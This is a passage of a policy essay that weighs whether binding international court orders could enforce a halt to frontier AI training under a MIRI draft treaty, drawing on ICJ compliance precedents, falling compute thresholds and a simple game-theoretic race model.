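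International judges can act within a day, as they did in LaGrand, but a halt order would bind governments, and companies do most of the training. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in Medellín v. Texas, Congress would probably have to pass a law before any order arrived, giving the president clear power to stop a training run. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), warns that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act.

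A breach would also be harder to see than a detained ship. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are, but inspectors need access to the chips to tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Smaller runs also become more powerful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After t years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need

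N = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

N falls to 10²² after about 4.2 years, and the draft requires no approval below that level. The draft therefore also bans some research. That ban is even harder to check, because a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to break it.

A pause in AI training is easy to reverse, because a company can save a half-trained model and continue later. Similarly, Pakistan could obey the order to postpone Jadhav's execution and still win its case. But in a race, a government may care most about lost time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also think the halt they propose might last decades, and obeying an order for that long is more like giving up territory than postponing an execution.

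Payment could not replace a halt, because the harm from a breach might be impossible to measure or reverse. But it could make a halt easier to accept. For example, the US government could take over privately owned chips and pay their owners the compensation the Constitution requires.

### Why the rival's choice matters

Most of the rulings in earlier sections required one state to act. With AI, each government's best choice depends on whether the other also stops. Say a government values the outcome at S if both stop, R if both race, W if it races alone and L if it stops alone, and that q is the chance that the rival will stop. Stopping is then the better choice if

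qS + (1 − q)L > qW + (1 − q)R

If racing alone is worth more than a joint halt (W > S), and racing together is better than falling behind (R > L), the government will race whatever its rival does. A ruling would change that choice only if it brought a penalty large enough to change those values. If the government prefers a joint halt to racing alone (S > W), it should stop once q, the chance that its rival stops, is high enough. With the invented values S = 10, W = 6, R = 2 and L = 0, it should stop when q is above one third.

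A credible finding that a threshold has been reached, binding or not, could lower W by persuading governments that even the winner might lose control of its AI. Inspections and a duty to stop could raise q, but only if each government believed the other would respect them. MIRI thinks that everybody loses the race, and that governments would therefore prefer a joint halt if they understood the danger. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will win the race suggests that some people who take the danger seriously would disagree.

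### The closest precedents

France's refusal in 1973 to obey an order to interrupt its nuclear tests is probably the closest match in subject, because the order concerned a major power's weapons programme that affected other countries. But only France had to stop, and other countries could detect its tests from far away. If the case has a lesson for AI, it is that a government may give up a dangerous activity more easily when it can still get most of what it wants, as France did by testing underground. The MIRI draft allows companies to keep running existing models and could exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

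Russia ignored an equally urgent order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This suggests that a government may not comply once it has committed itself to a course of action, though Russia was already fighting, and in practice the order required much more of Russia than of Ukraine.

The most encouraging precedents are orders that required both sides to stop, which Burkina Faso and Mali obeyed in 1986 and Italy and India obeyed in 2015. They show that mutual restraint can work, but Burkina Faso and Mali had already agreed on a ceasefire and had brought their dispute to the Court together. The order to Italy and India, in the Enrica Lexie case, concerned two criminal suspects, and neither case threatened a major power's security.

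A state could get around a halt as Japan arguably got around the Whaling judgment, by closing one programme and starting another. Similarly, a company could keep training an old model instead of starting a new one, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.

Most of the MIRI draft's precedents are arms control treaties. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had to phase out more than four thousand warheads each, with hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The two powers negotiated these limits without a court order, and both could check them. The treaty is therefore better evidence that a halt could work than any ICJ ruling against a major power.

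Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi also followed an agreement with staged deadlines and outside witnesses. Scher and colleagues propose to start with transparency and build up to a full halt. A footnote in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the If Anyone Builds It version of the text, advises against smaller steps that only keep a later halt possible, because the drafters think the situation is already out of hand. Staged deadlines worked in Bakassi after Nigeria had agreed to leave, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to halt AI training.

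Major powers refused to comply with any of the four rulings in the earlier table that concerned a war, a rebel army, nuclear weapons or military bases. These four cases are not a fair sample, and even if they were, they would be compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. They support pessimism about compliance with a halt order, but not a precise forecast.

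### Would binding force help?

A binding order would set the same clear rule for every government. Without one, each state could decide for itself whether a model was dangerous, and companies that stopped training would fall behind those that did not. The order could also require regular reports, a duty that states have met every time the ICJ has imposed it since 2001. If a state refused to comply, the others would have legal grounds for sanctions, and national courts could act against companies where the law allowed it. The legal scholars Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton want urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, as they write in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026).

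But the states that matter most might not join if orders are binding. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. France, the United States and Britain all narrowed their consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction after cases that touched their security. The MIRI draft addresses this problem by giving Washington and Beijing a veto, but then the order binds every government except the two whose companies lead the field. Smaller states may see little reason to accept such an order.

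Giving states legal grounds to respond to a breach would also create a risk that most earlier rulings did not. Retaliation at the WTO usually means higher tariffs, but under the MIRI draft one nuclear power could treat another's breach as permission to attack its data centres. A government that feared such an attack might hide its training more carefully instead of stopping it.

The record gives more support to binding duties to declare large data centres, report training runs and admit inspectors than to a binding order to halt. Governments give up less by reporting and admitting inspectors than by halting, and without reports and inspections they could not know whether their rivals had stopped. Myanmar's twelve reports are a reason not to rely on governments' own reports, so inspectors would have to be able to check the chips.
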